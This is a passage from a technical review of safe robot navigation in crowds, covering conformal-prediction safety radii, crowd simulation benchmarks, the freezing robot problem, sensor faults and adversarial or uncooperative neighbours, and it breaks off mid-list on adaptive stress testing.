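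The learned policy has no guarantee of its own, because nothing prevents the network from steering into a region. The cost limit applies to the average over training runs, so a policy that cuts deep into a region in one run out of 50 can meet the same limit as one that grazes a region in every run. Yao and colleagues therefore describe the result as expected safety. A planner constraint like that of Lindemann and colleagues would connect the regions to the robot's actual movements, but it would also bring back the risk that no plan is permitted.

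The main tests also could not reveal any shift caused by the robot, because the pedestrians ignored it. In a separate test, Yao and colleagues trained policies among pedestrians who made way for the robot. These policies collided in 49.5% of runs when the pedestrians ignored the robot and in 0.9% when they made way. Policies trained among pedestrians who ignored the robot did better in both settings, colliding in 2.9% and 0.1% of runs respectively.

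### When a new policy changes how people walk

Engineers could account for the robot's influence by recalibrating after every policy change. They would run the current policy many times, calculate a new radius, plan with it and repeat. But each new policy would then rely on a radius calculated from people's reactions to the previous one. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, tried this in a simulation where a pedestrian moved away from a car and the predictor ignored that reaction. In the first few rounds, coverage fell to almost zero, against a target of 90%. These misses did not necessarily mean collisions, because the pedestrian was moving away from the car.

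Their own method adds a margin for the change of policy. Suppose that changing the car's controls by some amount can move the pedestrian by at most β times that amount. A radius that was valid for the old policy is then valid for the new one after adding β times the change. But the new policy depends on the new radius, so the method has to work out both together. If the latest runs give a radius q that is smaller than the current radius r, the next radius is

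(q + κr) / (1 + κ),

where κ limits how far the pedestrian can move for each metre of change in the radius. In a simulation of one drone among five others, r began at 8 m, q was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 m. After five rounds it was about 1 m.

Coverage met the 90% target in both simulations. In the drone simulation, simple recalibration was just as safe. According to the team, this was because every drone had learned to avoid collisions during training, so changing one drone's policy hardly affected the others.

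The guarantee depends on knowing β, which is difficult with people. A pedestrian might wait at the kerb if a car is three seconds away but step out if it is slightly further off. A tiny change in the car's speed would then change the pedestrian's position by several metres, and no useful β would exist. The method also needs a first radius that is already safe. The car–pedestrian study used 1,000 runs per round, which are far easier to collect in simulation than on a real street. A separate theorem shows that the radius converges if κ is below 1/3, but the drones' κ was 0.6, so the theorem does not cover them.

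*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* instead simulates how people would respond to the robot's latest plan, calibrates on those responses and plans again. The reliability of its regions therefore depends on how accurately it simulates people. Binny also alternates between planning and recalibration, and gives conditions under which the process converges. In simulations with two or three agents, this approach improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

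For teams of robots, Cherenson and Panagou add a similar margin for changes in the robots' behaviour. Because robots on the same mission influence one another, the method uses one error per mission for each type of robot. If one robot in five may exceed its limit, the method uses the second largest of the five errors. Engineers therefore have to count missions instead of robots, as they count runs for the rule of three.

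### Neighbours who enter or leave the sensing radius

When someone comes within range, the robot has no record of how well it predicts that person. Yao and colleagues start each new pedestrian with a radius of 0.1 m for the first predicted step, rising to 0.5 m for the fifth. In the example they plotted, these radii were too small at first, because the predictor had seen too little of the person's movement, but were large enough after several steps. Someone who steps out from behind a cupboard one metre away may reach the robot before that happens.

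Lindemann and colleagues assume a fixed group of pedestrians whom the robot can always observe, and leave groups that change in size to later work. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) describes a planner that considers only obstacles within its sensing range and predicts the movements of some of them. The method still assumes that the robot does not influence how they move.

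*Predictive Semantic Safety* counts a missing prediction as an infinite error during calibration. During use, it assumes that an object without a valid prediction could be anywhere. This keeps the guarantee valid but can make the region too large to be useful. If predictions were missing on five of the 99 occasions in the example room, the 95th smallest error would be infinite.

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, include missing pedestrians in the guarantee itself. Their planner adapts its radii during the run and checks each plan against them before moving. If the plan fails, it tries a set of slower or braking manoeuvres. The team proves that the share of steps with too little clearance is at most the sum of

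- the target failure rate;
- the share of steps in which the robot fails to track a relevant pedestrian;
- the share in which no available manoeuvre passes the check;
- a term that shrinks as the run gets longer.

If the target is 5%, pedestrians go untracked in 3% of steps, and the robot has no approved manoeuvre in 4%, the limit is 12% plus the last term. That term shrinks slowly, and halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps. The robot can count the steps in which it has no approved manoeuvre but not the pedestrians it failed to detect, so engineers need an outside record to calculate the limit.

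In simulations with 4 to 12 pedestrians, the robot succeeded in at least 80% of runs in every setting and collided in at most 10%. Each setting had only ten runs, so even a setting with no collisions is compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%. Guo and colleagues also tested an earlier planner that treats adaptive regions as strict constraints. Against eight oncoming pedestrians, it never reached its goal within the time limit because its regions grew so large that it had to take long detours.

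## Experiments in simulated crowds

Yao and colleagues counted collisions in simulated crowds, as most researchers who train crowd policies do. The number of pedestrians and the way they respond to the robot can each change the collision rate severalfold.

### How a crowd benchmark works

A benchmark consists of an arena, a rule that moves the pedestrians, a robot and a way of scoring its runs. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018), which introduced the SARL policy, places pedestrians at random on a circle of radius 4 m and sends each one to the opposite side. They avoid one another using ORCA, with settings that vary between pedestrians. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) lists other situations to test, including ones where the robot has to join, face or cross a stream of people, or make its way out of a crowd that is standing still.

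*Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (Li and Garcke, 2026) describes the settings of CrowdNav++, a harder benchmark from 2023. Twenty pedestrians with radii of 0.3 to 0.5 m share a square 12 m wide. Their top speeds range from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s, and each has a 50% chance every second of switching to a new goal. The robot has a radius of 0.2 m, a top speed of 1 m/s and a sensing radius of 6 m, and it picks a new velocity every quarter of a second. A run ends when the robot reaches its goal, hits a pedestrian or 50 s pass. The main score is the success rate over 500 runs with crowds not used in training. Researchers also report travel time, path length and how often the robot enters people's personal space.

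### Density and the number of neighbours

The density ρ is the number of pedestrians divided by the floor area. In an evenly spread crowd, a robot has on average

ρπr²

pedestrians within a distance r. The table applies this formula to several arenas. The first two come from *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025), which uses them as its low-density and high-density tests. The last two come from Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*.

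| Pedestrians and arena | Pedestrians per m² | Expected number within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in a circle of radius 4 m | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| 20 in a circle of radius 6 m | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| 20 in a square 12 m wide (CrowdNav++) | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| 11 to 16 in a square 3 m wide | 1.22 to 1.78 | 3.8 to 5.6 |
| 21 in a square 3 m wide | 2.33 | 7.3 |

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal list 0.10 agents per m² as the highest density in the original tests of SARL, CADRL and several later policies. The example room, with ten robots on 100 m² of floor, has the same density. At that density, a robot can usually deal with people one at a time. At 2.33 agents per m², it has several people within arm's reach, and dodging one can put it in another's way.

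The formula does not account for the edges of the arena. In a square 3 m wide, part of the circle around the robot often lies outside, so a robot at a random spot would have about 5.4 of the 21 pedestrians within 1 m. Two benchmarks with the same density can also leave the robot very different amounts of room if their pedestrians differ in size. Twenty-one pedestrians as large as those in CrowdNav++ would cover about 10.8 m², more than the 9 m² of floor, so those in the dense arena must be smaller.

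### Why a policy can fail when the crowd grows

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal trained a policy with 11 to 16 pedestrians and tested it, without further training, in crowds of up to 21. A larger crowd can make a network perform worse even if each pedestrian behaves as before.

A network with fixed slots for its neighbours needs a filler value for the empty ones. Training programs usually also rescale each input by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If no crowd in training has more than 16 people, slot 17 always contains the filler and its standard deviation is close to zero. If the filler is 5 m, the program divides by 0.01 m, and a 17th pedestrian appears 2 m away, the rescaled input is (2 − 5)/0.01 = −300, while ordinary inputs mostly lie between −3 and 3.

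Attention does not need a fixed number of input slots for neighbours, but the closest people receive less of the total attention weight as the crowd grows. A network could compensate by giving close neighbours higher scores, but it is not trained to do this for crowds larger than those in the training data.

The team's own policy, PSS-Social, takes in the nearest pedestrians, up to a fixed number, and assigns them to slots in order of distance, starting with the closest. Any slots beyond the limit contain the filler both in training and in use. The policy also takes in a few numbers that summarise the whole crowd, such as how many people are within certain distances. The program clips each of these numbers to a fixed range.

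The training reward also takes crowd size into account. Each state has a score

Φ = −w × (distance to the goal) − η × (cost of being close to people),

where w is a fixed weight. For each step, the robot receives γΦ(next) − Φ(now) on top of its ordinary reward, where γ is the discount for delay. Approaching someone therefore costs points before any collision happens, and moving away earns them back.

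The factor η shrinks as more people gather around the robot. Suppose a step towards the goal earns 0.10 points but loses 0.03 for each person it brings the robot closer to. With two people nearby, the step gains 0.04 points overall. With seven, it loses 0.11, so the robot scores higher by standing still. If η divides the penalty by the number of people nearby, the step gains 0.07 in both cases.

### What happened with 21 pedestrians

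The team compared PSS-Social with five other methods. LSTM-RL receives the same inputs but uses a recurrent network and lacks the extra reward. DS-RNN and SARL are learned policies that use attention. ORCA and the social force model, which here steer the robot, receive the exact position and velocity of every pedestrian. Each entry in the table is the percentage of 500 runs in which the robot reached its goal without a collision.

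| Method | 11 pedestrians | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSS-Social | 96.2 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 86.4 |
| ORCA | 95.2 | 92.8 | 87.8 | 83.6 | 74.8 |
| LSTM-RL | 91.2 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 |
| Social force model | 42.6 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| DS-RNN | 43.6 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 22.0 | 12.0 |
| SARL | 47.0 | 34.0 | 28.0 | 16.6 | 9.8 |

With 21 pedestrians, PSS-Social reached its goal in about 99% of runs, but in only 86.4% without a collision. Runs in this benchmark continue after a collision, so in roughly one run in eight the robot hit at least one person and still reached its goal. The robot stood still less than 1% of the time.

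Among the other methods, ORCA froze more as the crowd grew, and with 21 pedestrians it collided or failed to arrive in 25% of runs. DS-RNN failed in 88% of runs and SARL in 90%. Both collided often and also froze more at higher densities.

PSS-Social's lead of more than 60 percentage points over learned methods, reported in the paper's abstract, holds for DS-RNN and SARL, but its lead over LSTM-RL is 11.6 points. DS-RNN and SARL also succeeded in fewer than half of the runs with 11 pedestrians, a number they had trained with, so they must have had some problem in this arena besides diluted attention in a crowd of unfamiliar size.

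The trips were also short. If starts and goals are spread evenly over a square 3 m wide, the average straight-line distance between them is about 1.6 m. A 16 m route through an equally dense crowd would be about as long as ten such trips. If the trips were independent, the robot would complete all ten without a collision 23% of the time.

The team then removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. Without the limit on slots, the policy did exactly as well with up to 15 pedestrians, but its success rate fell to 25.4% with 17 and 2.0% with 21. This is strong evidence for the filler-value explanation, because the success rate collapses just when slots that were always empty in training start to fill. When the slots were not ordered by distance, the policy succeeded in only 39.0% of runs even with 11 pedestrians.

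The reward had a smaller effect. With 21 pedestrians, the policy succeeded in 79.6% of runs without the extra reward, 80.4% with the extra reward and a constant η, and 86.4% when η also varied. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the results without the extra reward had a standard deviation of 6.7 points across five random seeds, about as large as the 6.8-point improvement. Even without the extra reward, PSS-Social's simpler network did better than LSTM-RL, which suggests that LSTM-RL's recurrent network partly explains its weaker performance.

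### The freezing robot argument

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, which occurs once the robot's surroundings pass a certain level of complexity. Standstills caused by a safety filter are different because they can occur in front of a single fixed obstacle.

Many researchers blamed uncertain predictions and tried to make them more accurate. Trautman's argument that even perfect predictions would not be enough runs as follows:

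1. Suppose the planner has the exact future path of every person, and treats these paths as fixed whatever the robot does.
2. The robot then has to find a route through the space that the paths leave free.
3. Any route that avoids n + 1 people also avoids the first n, so each additional person can only remove routes.
4. The floor area stays the same, so with enough people no acceptable route is left.
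5. Uncertain predictions make each person take up more space, so they can only make this worse.

For example, three people might walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 3 m wide. Each person is 0.6 m wide, with gaps of 0.3 m between them and beside the walls. The robot is also 0.6 m wide, so it cannot fit through any of the gaps, although they add up to 1.2 m. If two neighbours each move 0.2 m away from the other, the gap between them widens to 0.7 m and the robot can pass. A planner that treats people's paths as fixed cannot find this route, however accurate its predictions are.

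The argument shows that such a planner fails above some density, but not what that density is. Separate predictions can work well in a sparse crowd, as Trautman acknowledges. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) points out that a crowd can also disable a robot by hiding the landmarks it uses to locate itself.

### Planning on people's cooperation

Trautman's remedy is to include people's cooperation in the predictions, and he considers two ways to do this. In one, the planner predicts how people would respond to each route the robot might take. If the model assumes that everyone gives way, it will predict that the crowd parts for any route the robot picks. Trautman rejects this approach because it would make the robot overaggressive and potentially dangerous.

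He instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts all the paths together, including the robot's own. His model starts with a separate prediction for each agent. It then multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by

1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

for each pair of agents at each moment, where d is the distance between them, h sets how much room they keep, and α sets how strongly they avoid one another. With α = 0.99, this factor is 0.01 if two agents would be in the same place, 0.40 if they are a distance h apart and 0.99 at 3h. The most probable combination is therefore usually one in which everybody shifts a little. The robot follows its own part of that combination and recalculates as it receives new observations.

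If someone does not make room, the robot's observations should gradually outweigh its expectation that they will, and it goes around them. But this takes time, which a robot with limited sensing may not have. Suppose a robot in the example room drives at 1 m/s towards the cleaner, who is walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. It can brake at 1 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 s. It detects her when their edges are 3.4 m apart, and the passive safety formula requires it to start braking at 2.25 m. They close that difference in 0.46 s. If the robot waits longer than that to find out whether she will step aside, it may still be moving when they touch.

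People also cooperate less than some planners assume. CoHAN, for example, assumes that people and robots contribute equally to avoiding collisions. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026), which tested CoHAN and other planners, estimates that the robot contributed significantly more than the people at both of its test sites. At one site, people were on average "not even minimally cooperative", possibly because the robot there was small and easy to ignore.

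*Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) reports tests of CoHAN for hospitals. In some runs at a doorway, the robot planned on the same assumption, that the person would move aside too, so it did not plan to do more of the avoiding than the person. When the doorway stayed blocked, the robot avoided a collision by backing away until it was free.

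Assuming cooperation does not always prevent freezing either. ORCA relies on reciprocity, yet it froze increasingly often in the dense arena. *Learning Contact-based Navigation in Crowds* warns that people may trip over a robot that suddenly stops, which could hurt them more than the collision the robot was trying to avoid.

### How policies exploit simulated pedestrians

The pedestrians in *Crowd-Robot Interaction* avoid one another, and in the visible setting they also avoid the robot. In the invisible setting, they ignore it. Many researchers choose to train in the invisible setting. *Learning Crowd Behaviors in Navigation with Attention-based Spatial-Temporal Graphs* (2024) explains that if pedestrians overreact to the robot, it learns to head straight for its goal and pass too close to people. Yao and colleagues trained policies among pedestrians who made way for the robot, and these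 policies did much worse when pedestrians ignored it.

Robots that are invisible to the simulated crowd can also take a shortcut by going around everyone. This detour is attractive because the crowd never makes room for them, which is the premise of the freezing argument. Li and Garcke found that the CrowdNav++ arena had no walls. In 16.1% of the runs counted as successes, the CrowdNav++ policy had left the square and gone around the crowd. ORCA did so in 31.8% of its successes.

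They then added walls, counted contact with a wall as a collision, and retrained the policies. CrowdNav++ succeeded in 74.5% of runs, down from the published 87.0%. If the original evaluation had counted every run that left the square as a failure, the success rate would have been about 73%, so the loss of this shortcut can explain nearly the whole drop.

Li and Garcke's own policy also used the shortcut, in 19.8% of its successes, but walls reduced its success rate less, from 90.6% to 84.7%. Like Koirala and Campbell's policy, it turns random noise into a short plan, here five velocities covering the next 1.25 s. It first learns from 3,000 ORCA runs and is then improved by reinforcement learning. A version that produced only one velocity at a time succeeded in 73.7% of runs with walls, about the same as CrowdNav++. Planning several steps at once seems to matter much more when there is no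 way around the crowd than in the open arena, where it added only 4.4 points.

Simulated pedestrians that see the robot can cooperate too much. In *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the pedestrians use ORCA and treat the robot as another ORCA agent, so they reliably do their share of the avoiding. The paper suggests that more realistic pedestrians would improve the robot's performance with no other change to the method.

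*From Crowd Simulation to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Fraichard and Levesy, 2020) tests whether the rules that move simulated crowds could also steer a real robot. These rules rely on two assumptions that would not hold for a real robot. With both assumptions relaxed, all three techniques tested had safety problems that would cause collisions in the real world. Smooth movement in a simulated crowd is therefore weak evidence that its rules are safe outside the simulator.

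In a later study, *Characterizing the Complexity of Social Robot Navigation Scenarios*, Stratton, Hauser and Mavrogiannis (2024) tested several navigation methods under varied conditions. Performance dropped most in dense and narrow surroundings, while mixing pedestrians with different policies had a smaller effect. This smaller effect is compatible with Fraichard and Levesy's earlier results, because Stratton and colleagues changed the robot's surroundings and the mix of people in them, whereas Fraichard and Levesy removed assumptions on which the avoidance method relied.

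Researchers can also fit pedestrian models to real behaviour. Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024), in *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*, extend the social force model with a force that represents the robot's influence on people, and estimate its strength from recorded pedestrian paths. They can then simulate the same people with and without this force and measure how far the robot makes them deviate. They call this a proof of concept. People might respond differently to a robot that is larger, faster or less polite than the one in the recordings.

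### Following one person through a crowd

A robot following someone through a crowd would lose the person if it waited for a gap. In *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for this task in walled rooms up to 20 m wide, with scattered obstacles and 40 people. The density in the largest rooms was 0.10 people per m². The robot has a top speed of 1.2 m/s and detects people within 5 m. A run succeeds if the robot has no collision and never falls more than 5 m behind.

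The policy receives running estimates of its prediction errors, as in Yao and colleagues' work, but it is trained with separate cost limits for lagging behind, getting too close to people, and getting too close to obstacles.

Changing the limits for people's safety and for lagging behind had more predictable effects than changing reward weights. With a stricter limit for people and a looser one for lagging behind, the robot hit someone in 8.8% of runs and lost its target in 10.1%. With the opposite settings, the rates were 14.2% and 3.2%. In a version that used a single reward, doubling the weight on people's safety reduced the rate of collisions with people only from 12.88% to 12.80%. Doubling the weight on following left the average following distance unchanged and made both collisions and lost targets more common.

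Gong and colleagues then tested the finished policy in four unfamiliar settings without retraining it. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome.

| Setting | Success | Hit a person | Hit an obstacle | Lost the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Corridor | 89.8 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 15% of people rushing | 70.6 | 19.4 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| Social force model instead of ORCA | 64.3 | 20.1 | 13.6 | 2.0 |
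| Walking in groups | 59.7 | 32.6 | 0 | 7.7 |

The corridor was easier than the training rooms, even though it was only 4.5 m wide and its 20 pedestrians gave a density of 0.17 per m². This does not fit the pattern that Stratton and colleagues found for narrow, dense places. One likely reason is that the pedestrians sorted themselves into two opposite streams, which made them easier to predict. The robot also hardly ever hit an obstacle or lost its target there. A simpler version of the policy, trained with a single reward and no error estimates, collided with people more often in the corridor than in the training rooms (21.0% versus 15.8%), but its overall success rate was still higher in the corridor.

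Rushing pedestrians walked at 1.4 to 1.7 m/s, so they could all catch up with the robot. They made up only 15% of the crowd, but collisions with people nearly doubled. Groups tripled collisions, because a group takes up more space and forces the robot into wider detours while its target keeps walking.

The social force results conflict with those of Yao and colleagues, whose policy had fewer collisions when social force pedestrians replaced ORCA ones. Their social force pedestrians kept further apart, while those of Gong and colleagues bunched together in dense places and changed speed more abruptly. Switching to a social force model can therefore make a crowd easier or harder to cross, depending on the simulator.

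Researchers can use simulation to compare policies in the same crowd and to find which part of a method causes a failure, as they did with PSS-Social's slots. Simulation is much less reliable for predicting how often a robot will hit people in a real building. Gong and colleagues' policy hit someone in 8.5% to 32.6% of runs, depending only on where the simulated people were and how they walked.

The team also ran the policy on a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner. It completed seven of ten trips. The three failures came from moving obstacles that the robot did not detect, errors in locating walls, and a person who walked faster than the robot could drive. A simulator that gives a policy the exact positions of people and walls cannot reproduce the first two problems.

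## Tests with faulty sensors and uncooperative or hostile agents

In most simulations, an agent has accurate sensor readings, a working radio and neighbours that behave as they did in training. Some researchers remove one of these conditions and measure how much worse the agents do.

### Noisy and missing readings

In *Don't Risk It!*, Pulicken, Nanwani and colleagues (2026) added random errors with a standard deviation of 5 cm to every distance measured by a simulated robot's laser scanner. The robot crossed a lobby among 35 or 45 pedestrians, using one of four planners. DWA and TEB are conventional planners, while SCOPE and the team's own planner, DRIP, use networks that predict from recent scans which parts of the floor people will occupy. DRIP also estimates how close each possible path would come to an obstacle, and how uncertain that estimate is. The table gives the percentage of runs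 in which the robot arrived within 90 s without a collision, based on 100 runs with clean scans and 50 with noisy ones.

| Planner | 35 pedestrians, clean | 35 pedestrians, noisy | 45 pedestrians, clean | 45 pedestrians, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 79 | 38 | 74 | 52 |
| TEB | 71 | 30 | 76 | 20 |
| SCOPE | 80 | 66 | 78 | 64 |
| DRIP | 87 | 82 | 85 | 86 |

With 50 runs, a success rate of 86% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so DRIP's small changes may be due to chance. The drops for DWA and TEB are much too large for chance to explain.

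An error of 5 cm can matter because a planner often reacts to the nearest reading. If 100 beams hit a wall, the shortest reading is on average about 12.5 cm too short. Speed estimates suffer more, as a robot that compares two readings taken 0.1 s apart would typically misjudge a neighbour's speed by 0.7 m/s. With the noise, DWA braked repeatedly among 35 pedestrians and its average time rose from 13.5 s to 32 s, while TEB's average path grew from 5.5 m to 18 m. The success rate counts both collisions and runs that took too long as failures, so the noise may have reduced these planners' liveness more than their safety.

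Pulicken and colleagues attribute the result to DRIP's uncertainty estimates, which grow when the scans are noisy and steer the robot towards emptier routes. But more than half of DRIP's training data came from real robots with noisy sensors, and the team did not run the noise tests on a version without the uncertainty training. Training on noisy data may therefore explain part of the result.

Serra-Gómez and colleagues added errors of 6 to 12 cm to the neighbours' positions and found hardly any change in collisions over 1,000 runs per scenario. The errors went into the inputs of the network that chooses which drones to request plans from. The test therefore shows that the drones still requested plans from the right neighbours, but not that they could avoid a neighbour whose position they had misjudged.

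A sensor can also miss a neighbour. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, a 2025 paper on missed and false detections, examines an automated car following another on a motorway. When the car in front vanished from the sensor data for more than 0.4 s, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collisions came after the car in front reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 s late on average. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were rarer, but the gap fell below 1 m in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% normally. In the example room, an extra 0.6 s delay for both robots would raise the sensing radius they need from 1.8 m to 3 m.

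A policy may also depend heavily on one input. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, trained a service robot that receives each pedestrian's position, velocity and estimated time until contact. In a test with ten pedestrians, the team set this time to "no threat" for everyone and left the other inputs unchanged. The share of runs in which the robot hit a pedestrian rose from 17.4% to 56.5%. Policies retrained without the time estimate collided in 24.2% of runs, so the other inputs contain most of what a robot needs. The original policy had not learned to use them when the time estimate was wrong, perhaps because in training the positions had errors of 10 cm and the time estimate was exact.

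### Narrow views and hidden obstacles

*Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2020) tested DS-RNN with fields of view of 90°, 180° and 360°, using 500 simulated runs for each. Five pedestrians ignored the robot, which assumed that anyone outside its view kept walking in a straight line at their last observed velocity. With every field of view, DS-RNN succeeded more often than a simpler recurrent network, and its average trip took 11 to 12 s.

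ORCA's average arrival time was 9.1 s with the narrow view and 10.4 s with the full circle, but this does not mean that it coped better with the narrow view. The averages cover only successful runs, and a robot does not slow down for people beside it if it cannot detect them. The test was also mild, with about 0.04 pedestrians per m², so the narrow view seldom hid anyone the robot needed to avoid. The camera on the team's real robot covered only 69°.

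The direction in which a robot points a narrow sensor can matter more than the sensor's width. *SEAMLiS* (2026) tests this with robots that explore an area containing hidden obstacles. In one set of tests, robots that turned at a constant rate had a collision rate of 100% in groups of two and three. Robots that turned towards where they would learn most about the area had rates of 47% in pairs and 100% in groups of three. Robots that faced the way they were moving stayed safe but explored too cautiously. In one failure, a robot drove into an obstacle that its partner had already detected, because the obstacle was missing from its own map.

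Planners can also allow for obstacles that sensors cannot yet detect. *Occlusion-Aware Consistent Model Predictive Control for Robot Navigation in Occluded Obstacle-Dense Environments* (2025) compares conventional planners among boxes that hide one another. A planner that considered only visible boxes collided. Adding a risk region for hidden boxes prevented the collision but raised peak sideways acceleration from 3.7 to 7.6 m/s².

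The paper's own planner prepares several paths for different assumptions about what is hidden, and makes them share their first two seconds. It avoided the collision with a peak acceleration of 3.7 m/s². The peak was 7.0 m/s² without a shared section and 5.3 m/s² with a shared section of five seconds. The comparison shows whether each planner collided, but not how often it would.

### Errors chosen to mislead a policy

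Random noise seldom produces the most harmful error. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, searched for that error directly. Four agents shared one network on an 8-by-8 grid, and each observed only the 5-by-5 area around it. The inputs were zeros and ones, and the tests shifted each by at most 0.2. In the worst of 21 test settings, the share of agents that reached their goals fell from 95.8% to 2.5%.

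The assumption that similar observations lead to the same action fails here, and ordinary training does not require it to hold. One agent's wrong step blocks a neighbour, and all four agents share the weak points of the same network, so they usually end up in a jam.

Ahmed's first defence trains the network on disturbed observations and penalises it when a small disturbance changes its choice of action. Ahmed also keeps the version that does best under disturbance, not on clean inputs. The success rate rose to 59.2% in the worst setting and was 96.7% on clean inputs. The second defence also penalises the network when random noise changes its action. This raised the success rate in the worst setting to 77.5%, with 95.0% on clean inputs. Averaged over all 21 settings, however, the second defence was only 2.4 points better than the first.

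### Losing messages

Koirala and Campbell switched off all messages between four robots for part of each run, without warning. Under their flow-matching policy, a robot without messages can continue its last plan and revise it using its own observations. In the runs they illustrate, all four robots arrived without a collision when messages were missing for up to 75% of the steps. At 95%, only one robot arrived. Over 50 random layouts for each level of loss, the success rate fell gradually as more messages were lost, although they had not trained the policy with interruptions.

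An occasional message may be enough to keep a plan useful, which would reconcile this result with the team's other finding that only 31% of robots succeeded with no messages at all. If the losses are random, a robot that misses messages at 75% of steps receives them at one step in four on average, and a robot that misses them at 95% of steps receives them at one in twenty. One long outage would probably do more harm than the same number of missed steps scattered over time, because the robot could meet a new neighbour while following an old plan.

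### Neighbours that do not give way

Koirala and Campbell also replaced two of the robots with ones that drove to their goals and ignored the other robots. The collision rate rose from 3% to 19% in groups of four and from 6% to 19% in groups of eight. Most of these collisions could have been avoided. CADRL, which receives the state of every agent, had collision rates of 5% and 0% in the same two tests.

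A policy that trains only with copies of itself is vulnerable to such neighbours because it learns to rely on the copies' cooperation. With the reward of Fan and colleagues, driving on yields a higher expected reward than waiting a second as long as the risk of a collision is below 5.3%. If the copies nearly always give way, the policy learns to drive on. Suppose one neighbour in ten is then like the cleaner with her phone, and driving on in front of her leads to a collision. The risk is now 10%, so the robot should wait, but it did not learn to do so in training. It has also had little practice at getting out of the encounters that follow.

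Agents can also learn avoidance roles that suit only their training partners. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, trained two separate networks to cross each other's path on a grid. The starting positions were symmetric, but one agent learned to go straight and the other to go around it. An agent gets the most reward by going straight while the other makes way, somewhat less by making way, and far less if they collide. Once the roles are settled, neither agent can increase its reward by switching roles alone. The roles depend on which agent happens to find the reward first.

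If engineers pair agents from two separate training runs, and each agent is equally likely to have learned to go straight or to give way, both agents go straight and collide in a quarter of the pairs. Robots that share one network cannot have fixed roles, but they can learn a convention such as passing on the left. This convention fails when they meet another manufacturer's robots that pass on the right.

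Malmir and colleagues tested a milder kind of uncooperative neighbour. Their simulated pedestrians steer away from a robot that is in front of them and less than 2 m away, but they never slow down for it. The room is 10 m square, so ten pedestrians give the same density as in the example room. Across 10,000 runs for each crowd size, the robot ran out of time in fewer than 0.5% of them. It collided with a pedestrian in 4.5% of runs with five pedestrians and in 17.4% with ten.

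In most of these collisions, a person walked into the robot. With ten pedestrians, the person was approaching faster than the robot in 78% of collisions, and the robot was moving at less than 0.2 m/s in 38%. The robot cannot reverse, because its sensors face forwards. The team then added a rule that stopped the robot's forward motion whenever contact was less than a set time away.

| Rule | Collisions with 5 pedestrians | Collisions with 10 pedestrians | Out of time with 10 pedestrians |
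|---|---|---|---|
| No stop rule | 4.5% | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| Stop below 0.5 s | 3.8% | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| Stop below 1 s | 4.1% | 19.8% | 0.9% |
| Stop below 2 s | 5.7% | 30.9% | 14.0% |

Stopping early made collisions more frequent because pedestrians walked into the stationary robot. Contact with a robot at rest does not breach passive safety, but this benchmark counts it as a failure. Malmir and colleagues consider a brief stop the safer choice among real people. Their training discouraged stopping by rewarding forward motion and penalising timeouts as heavily as collisions.

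### Neighbours trained to cause failures

Researchers can also train neighbouring agents to make a policy fail. Cars that follow fixed rules leave many situations untested, so *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces them with cars that learn from a reward for causing failures. Driving policies trained among the rule-following cars earned less reward among the adversarial ones. The paper also proposes a defence.

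A learned adversary can behave unrealistically, for example by simply ramming the car under test, which reveals little about that car's policy. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) tries to keep the traffic plausible. In one example, two cars narrow the space open to the car under test until it collides or nearly collides. Across the tests, the adversaries mainly reduced the tested car's progress and its time to collision, and hardly changed how well it followed traffic rules. A planner trained against them reacted earlier and avoided failures in the same scenes. These scenes are selected examples, so they show that such training can help but not how often.

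### Searching for the likeliest failure

Almost any avoidance system fails if its neighbours behave badly enough. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most probable sequence of events that leads to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat this search as a reinforcement learning problem:

1. At each step, the search program chooses a disturbance, such as a turn by another aircraft.
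2. It receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, so unlikely events cost more.
3. If the run ends in a failure, it receives a bonus. Otherwise it loses points in proportion to how far apart the agents stayed.
4. It repeats the run many times and concentrates on the choices that have scored best.

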